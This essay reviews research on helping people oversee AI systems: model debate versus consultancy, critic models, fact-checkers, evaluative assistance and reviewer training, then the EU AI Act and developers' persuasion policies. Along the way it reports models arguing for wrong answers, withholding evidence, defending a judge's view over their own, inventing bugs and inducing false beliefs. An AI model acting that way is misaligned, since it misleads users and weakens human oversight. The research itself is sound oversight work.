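In a model-versus-model debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one assigned answer and the judge can question it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, set out versions of both that later experiments adapted. In their main experiment, people played the debaters. A debate went like this:

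1. The judge reads a question about a short story, with one right and one wrong answer, and says how likely each is. She can't read the story.
2. Two debaters who have the story write opening statements at the same time, each for an assigned answer.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and updates her probabilities.
4. Each debater replies in up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be verified quotations from the story.
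5. The judge asks for another round or ends the debate with her final probabilities.

The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she assigns to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. If her confidence is justified, her expected score is −0.72 at 80% and −0.47 at 90%. A round that takes her from 80% to 90% raises her expected score by 0.25, which exceeds the 0.05 penalty, so she should ask for it.

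Consultancy follows the same pattern with one expert, who argues for the right answer half the time and has twice the space. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. But an ordinary assistant isn't wrong half the time.

Irving and colleagues first made the case for debate in 2018, arguing that lying should be harder than refuting a lie. An opponent has a reason to look for errors and may know things that the judge doesn't. In the speed camera example, an opponent could point out that the town chose junctions that had just had a bad year. That might be enough to show the flaw to a reader who would not have found it herself. When a model misleads with true statements, an opponent can also supply the facts it left out.

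However, the debater with the wrong answer also objects to the opponent's claims, so the judge hears objections to true claims as well as false ones. Debate helps only if the judge finds valid objections more convincing than invalid ones.

### When debaters could quote a hidden text

When humans played the experts in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. In 46% of the mistakes after debate, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the mistakes after consultancy, the consultant had withheld the relevant evidence from the judge. More skilful experts should therefore make debate work better and consultancy work worse. But when GPT-4 played the experts, the researchers found no difference between the two procedures.

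Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from models, again with stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. People who can read the stories get about 89% of such questions right, or somewhat more, so debate made up for most of the disadvantage of not reading them. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read a transcript, so a judge's own objections apparently added nothing once an opponent was raising some.

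The researchers also selected the models' most persuasive arguments and showed them to language-model judges. This made the judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The truth advantage grew in these debates, although Jones and colleagues suggest that it may shrink as models become more persuasive.

These results depend on the quotations, which let the debaters prove that a sentence was in the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without this proof, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

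In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models as judges to test how much the hidden text mattered. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and even then judges did no better than when they were given the text themselves. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

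In another version, the consultant chose its own answer, as an ordinary assistant does. The judge was then equally convinced whether the consultant's choice was right or wrong. In the debate version, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices but also rejected a few more right ones.

### Debates about science without a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden text. Their questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose a statement before reading one debate and again afterward, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. The paper reports 507 human judgments across five experiments, but its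 tables add up to 493.

One debate concerned American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The debater defending the supposedly true statement argued that the United States had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights over land, and cited Concorde. The opponent replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A judge who had heard only the opponent might not have thought of Concorde.

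Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant. The debate judges corrected 19 wrong answers and abandoned four right ones. At the end, 39 of the 92 were wrong, including 35 of the 54 who had started out wrong. Their final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so on its own it is hard to distinguish from guessing.

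The debate group's low starting score exaggerates the improvement a little. The other groups began at around 50%, and the scores of people who are guessing would tend to move back towards 50% whatever they read. But this can't explain the whole improvement, because the judges changed 35% of their wrong answers and only 11% of their right ones.

Some errors may also be the researchers' own, since they wrote the statements and did not have experts check them. The "false" statement about supersonic flight is that the government paid for research and later changed its priorities. This is at least partly true, since Congress cancelled a publicly funded supersonic airliner in 1971.

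Carro and colleagues say that the benefit transferred to related questions, but their test provides no evidence of this. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same subject. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate. The 58.4% was not significantly different from chance (p = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests). Even without the correction, guessing would produce a score at least this far from 50% about one time in seven. The researchers point out that this group did about as well as the people who answered the question they had read about. But the difference between the groups could be anything from 15 points one way to 13 the other, which is far too uncertain to show that they performed equally well.

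Human judges did best when the researchers combined the votes of three people who had read the same debate, weighting each vote by that person's confidence. Accuracy was 65.3%, with 25 of the 72 groups choosing the wrong answer. The researchers formed the groups after the experiments, so the members did not meet as panels.

Simple majority voting reached 62.5% accuracy. Across the three experiments that supplied the votes, 59% of individual judgments were right after the debate, and a majority of three such people would be right 63% of the time if their errors were independent. Letting people talk to each other didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after it in the experiment with human discussion groups, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

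High confidence was some indication that a judgment was correct. In pooled data from two of the experiments, judgments made with at least 85% confidence were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. A reviewer who acted only on those would have to send the other 72% to someone else.

### Judges who already hold a view

Half of the judges in these experiments began with a false general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a working supersonic airliner. Debate raised these judges' accuracy on the specific question from 20% to 44%, but it remained below 50% in every format the researchers tried.

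Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied people with stronger beliefs. They asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease, with advice from copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources. Overall, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

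According to the paper's abstract, debate improved sceptics' accuracy by 4.7% and mainstream judges' accuracy by 15.2%. These figures are the differences between final scores after debate and after consultancy, and the difference for sceptics is not statistically significant. Both groups improved by about seven points with debate. They differed mainly in their response to consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

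The table, calculated from the two papers, shows what happened to answers that were right or wrong at the start. In the d′ values, changing an answer counts as a sign of doubting it.

| Judges | Procedure | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, all | Debate | 35% | 11% | 0.9 |
| Carro and colleagues, all | Consultancy | 41% | 44% | −0.1 |
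| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | Debate | 43% | 13% | 0.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | Consultancy | 42% | 36% | 0.2 |

In both experiments, people corrected wrong answers about as often with debate as with consultancy, but with debate they abandoned far fewer right ones. A debate opponent therefore helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, mostly by keeping those who are already right from being persuaded otherwise. An opponent is less useful to a reviewer who has already accepted an invented fact.

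The comparison also puts consultancy at a disadvantage because the consultant is wrong half the time. In the COVID-19 sessions, judges' final answers were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against it. If judges had reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would have been as accurate as in the debates, and a more reliable consultant would have made them more accurate. Debate makes most sense when a reviewer has reason to think that a model is unreliable or has instructions to mislead.

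Even when one side of a debate is true and the other false, both debaters might be arguing against the answer they would normally give, or neither might. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, 2025) studied this using moral and political questions that have no agreed answer. They first recorded which position each model consistently took, then told it about a judge who leaned the other way. The models often chose to defend the judge's position instead of their own.

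Arguments against a model's usual position won less often but tended to cite more evidence. A human judge who rewards an argument for looking well supported might therefore favour the wrong debater. The experiment could not test this, because its judges were models and its questions had no right answers. The second speaker also had a large advantage when debaters took turns, which is a good reason to have them write at the same time.

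### Models that criticize another model's answer

A critic model lists faults in an answer without having to argue for a different one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes critics that OpenAI trained to review code. These critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. This suggests that they rejected some of the critic's mistaken criticisms and were better than the critic at telling real bugs from invented ones.

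If a model criticizes every claim it reviews, a human reviewer can't tell from the mere presence of criticism whether a claim is flawed. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that five models asked to review a claim produced some criticism every time. A researcher read 100 of the reviews and found that 44 identified the real flaw and 56 criticized something else. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether each objection is sound, which may be as difficult as judging the original answer.

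People can catch a model's errors to some extent. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. But spotting a problem had little effect on their own ratings, which they revised nearly as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%).

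A better display may help too. Reviewers using the visual tool in *ExCritique* (2026) found more faulty explanations in a limited time than reviewers using a simpler tool. The visual tool could have made them better at telling faulty explanations from sound ones, or just stricter.

### Fact-checkers that show evidence or give a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), provides the clearest evidence for an aid that improves people's ability to tell accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. The researchers built a model that breaks a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini models. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

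People were still useful where the fact-checker's confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where it was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave the human raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. Showing raters only the search results and quotations helped them when the fact-checker was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding its verdict and confidence made raters rely on it too much. With this evidence alone, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. If the division of work stayed the same, the raters must have got about 85% of the difficult sentences right, up from 71%.

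A reviewer can herself compare a quotation from a source with the sentence under review, whereas a verdict is another claim to trust. A fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing, as it did with the false headlines.

However, the raters were checking finished text, at about 25 sentences an hour, and a live conversation is much harder to check. The persuasive models in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, which would take an hour and a half to check at that rate. Software could keep up, but a checker that is right 87.7% of the time would mislabel four or five of the 37 claims, and the listener would have to decide which labels to believe while the persuader kept talking. A correction after the conversation avoids that problem, and in the conspiracy experiments such corrections reversed the beliefs that models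 had induced.

### Asking reviewers to weigh the evidence

An assistant can also give reviewers something to think about instead of an answer. It can phrase its explanation as a question, such as whether something else could have caused a fall in crashes. Or it can present evidence for and against each option without recommending one, an approach researchers call evaluative AI.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested evaluative assistance on people deciding which legal provision a piece of online content broke. When the AI system was wrong, their odds of choosing the right provision were about 11 times as high with evaluative assistance as with ordinary explanations. For example, if 30% had chosen correctly with ordinary explanations, about 82% would have done so with evaluative assistance. The estimate is imprecise, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from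 4 to 28.

People did much worse when the system picked a provision close to the right one than when it picked an irrelevant one. Readers had the same difficulty with subtle fabrications, so an aid most needs to expose plausible mistakes.

People might also do better on wrong answers because they distrust the system in general. Jain and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations that contrast both sides reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice. They also cite work showing that people rely less on a system if they must commit to an answer before seeing its advice. This rule is easy to adopt, but relying less is an improvement only if people reject mostly bad advice.

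### Practice and training

Training reviewers may reduce their need for an aid or change which aid works. As raters in the Google DeepMind study gained practice, they became more accurate. The evidence that had helped them earlier stopped helping, and the versions with verdicts began to hurt their accuracy. An organization that tested an aid on new staff and then left it in place could make its experienced reviewers less accurate.

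The best debate results also came from practised judges. Khan and colleagues started with 30 people, kept the 21 who did best in a selection phase, and gave them weeks of practice. The judges in the science debates each saw only one debate and did far worse, though the hidden stories and verified quotations probably explain much of the difference.

The content of the training matters. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that people work better with a system after learning its particular strengths and weaknesses. People learned from feedback on individual answers to resist an adviser with a bad record, while a general warning made readers only slightly better at spotting fabrications. None of this research tests whether a course on language models, taken months earlier, helps someone in a persuasive conversation. A fair test would plant errors in the trainees' later work.

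### What the European Union's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and decide to disregard or override it. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

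Reviewers can use their power to override a wrong output only if they notice that it is wrong. Making them aware of over-reliance won't protect them much by itself if it helps as little as the warnings about fabrications did. The article requires effective oversight but sets no detection rate, so a company could give its reviewers an override button and a warning and still not know whether they catch any errors. It could find out by planting errors and measuring how often reviewers catch them and how often they flag correct outputs.

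For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally goes further and forbids action until two people have separately confirmed the match. Requiring separate confirmation fits the evidence from the debate experiments, where combining independent votes helped and discussion did not. If two reviewers performed like the experts in *EduPanel* and erred independently, at least one would object to 69% of wrong outputs, but also to 19% of correct ones, up from 10% for a single reviewer.

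Article 14 does little for people talking to a persuasive chatbot, because it concerns overseers working for the organization that uses the system. Many persuasive chatbots also aren't high-risk systems under the law, although systems intended to influence how people vote are.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is more directly relevant. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The person does not have to notice the technique for the ban to apply, which is sensible because people rarely do.

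Its conditions would still be hard to meet in many of the experimental cases. Models told to supply plenty of facts produced more false ones, apparently as a byproduct, so a company could argue that this was not a purposeful technique. A person who leaves a conversation with a false belief about vaccines or aircraft trails may not have made a decision yet, let alone a harmful one. Paltering would also be difficult to prove, because each statement would pass a fact-check and a regulator would have to show that the selection was deceptive.

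### How developers' frameworks treat persuasion

The large developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, to cover models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. This approach focuses on measuring the effect on people, as the persuasion experiments do, and doesn't assume that listeners will defend themselves. But the threshold is for severe harm on a large scale, so a model could mislead many individual users and remain below it.

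OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion as a risk category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it as one of four main categories. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Rules for models can help, as the instruction to use only true claims did in the conspiracy experiments. Investigators of misuse need some sign that a conversation has gone wrong, and user complaints would be a poor sign because people who have accepted a false claim have no reason to complain.
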